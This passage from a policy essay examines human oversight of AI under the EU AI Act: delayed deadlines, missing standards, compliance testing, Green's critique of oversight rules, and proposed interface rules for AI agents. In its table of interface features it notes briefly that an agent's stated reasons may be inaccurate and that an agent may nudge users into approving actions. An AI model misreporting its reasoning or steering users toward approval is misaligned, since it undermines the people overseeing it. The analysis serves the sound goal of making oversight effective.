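The list covers much of what being in command involves, but it sets no reaction time and no share of failures that an overseer must catch. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is especially hard to link to results. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing this bias. A provider might satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, but Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most silent defects despite a warning about the automatic check.

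### When the duties apply, and to which layers

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
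| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

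Many AI layers will fall outside Article 14. An agent that books someone's holiday, for example, is not normally a high-risk system. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but under the Omnibus, a system intended solely for user assistance, convenience or automation has no safety function. A layer sold only as a convenience might therefore avoid being classed as high-risk on this ground, even if it operates equipment that can hurt someone.

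Other layers come under separate laws. The Omnibus moves machinery to its own safety regulation, to which the Commission must add comparable requirements by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts civil aviation rules.

### Proving compliance

A company is legally presumed to comply if it follows a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. No such standard on human oversight was ready when the Omnibus passed. In December 2025, guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single planned standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies have since split up the work, and Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers only logging.

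Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, lists this part as a draft published on 7 August 2026 and open for public comment until 7 October. Its published table of contents includes clauses on the time available to react, cases in which a person can't intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. These are the right subjects, but a draft gives no presumption of compliance and its text may change. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a separate international document, was also a draft when its comment period ended in February 2026.

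Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether its overseer has been trained. Checklists are cheap, but the 737 MAX would have passed one that required switches to stop MCAS. An experiment can show whether people use the switches in time, but it takes money and specialist knowledge, and its results may not apply in another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment, for example whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

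Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. Small firms might also avoid AI because they can't tell whether they are within the law. One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to begin with a checklist and add an experiment if the answers are unclear.

A short test with seeded failures could be routine even where a full trial is too expensive, because missing three of ten failures is enough to show that something is wrong. Passing it would rule out only the worst arrangements. For duties concerning fairness, even a short test is difficult, because people disagree about which decisions are errors.

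### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The rules still make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposed to correct it. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that sold it.

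The same can happen outside government. When Boeing let MCAS rely on a single sensor, it assumed that pilots would respond quickly, though no one had yet shown that they would.

Defenders of such rules can reply that the AI Act requires *effective* oversight in addition to accuracy, robustness and risk management. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met those other requirements. On this reading, a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by having a person oversee it. But somebody has to check whether the oversight is effective. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Green, note that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

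Another reply, from Passi and Singh, is that builders and deployers should share responsibility for oversight with users. This answers the complaint about blame as long as the law or a contract gives builders and deployers specific tasks.

One can also argue that a weak overseer is better than none because she will catch some errors, but the strength of this defence depends on whether the alternative is the system without oversight or staff working without the system. If overseers cut a new system's errors from 10% to 5%, oversight appears to work, but an agency whose staff got only 3% of decisions wrong on their own now makes more mistakes than before. Green worries about this situation, and a test can detect it only if it includes the operators working without the system.

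Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve both. He does not conclude that agencies should remove human overseers. This process would be slow for every minor software purchase, but it is reasonable where the decisions affect people's benefits or freedom.

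### Regulating the interface

Regulators could also set rules for what an agent shows its user and which controls it offers. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, compare this with existing laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails or make websites usable for people with disabilities. They examined 22 agent systems and found six features that a law could require:

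| Feature | What it gives the user | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A record she can follow live or later | Stated reasons may be inaccurate, and too much detail overwhelms her |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | Some actions may already be in progress |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | She may be present without paying attention |
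| Custom rules | A say in when the agent must ask | The rules may be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge her to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to correct what the agent has stored about her | Developers may hide it deep in a menu |
| Sandbox status | A sign that the agent is confined to a safe area and that the barrier still holds | A poor indicator may give false reassurance |

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with the features that companies have the least reason to offer voluntarily. Many agents already show their plans because customers like seeing them, but few show whether their sandbox is intact.

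Rules of this kind are easier to enforce than a general duty of effective oversight, because an inspector can press the pause button and see what happens. They could also cover ordinary consumer agents, which Article 14 mostly does not. But a required feature may not help people catch errors. In Yan's experiment, the participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. A law that required custom rules on the assumption that they improve control could repeat the mistake Green describes.

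Feng and colleagues recognise this risk and call for tests of how such rules affect users. They also want outside evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to check that each required feature exists and works as expected. An evaluator could do both in one session by deliberately introducing a failure and recording whether ordinary users stop it with the legally required control.
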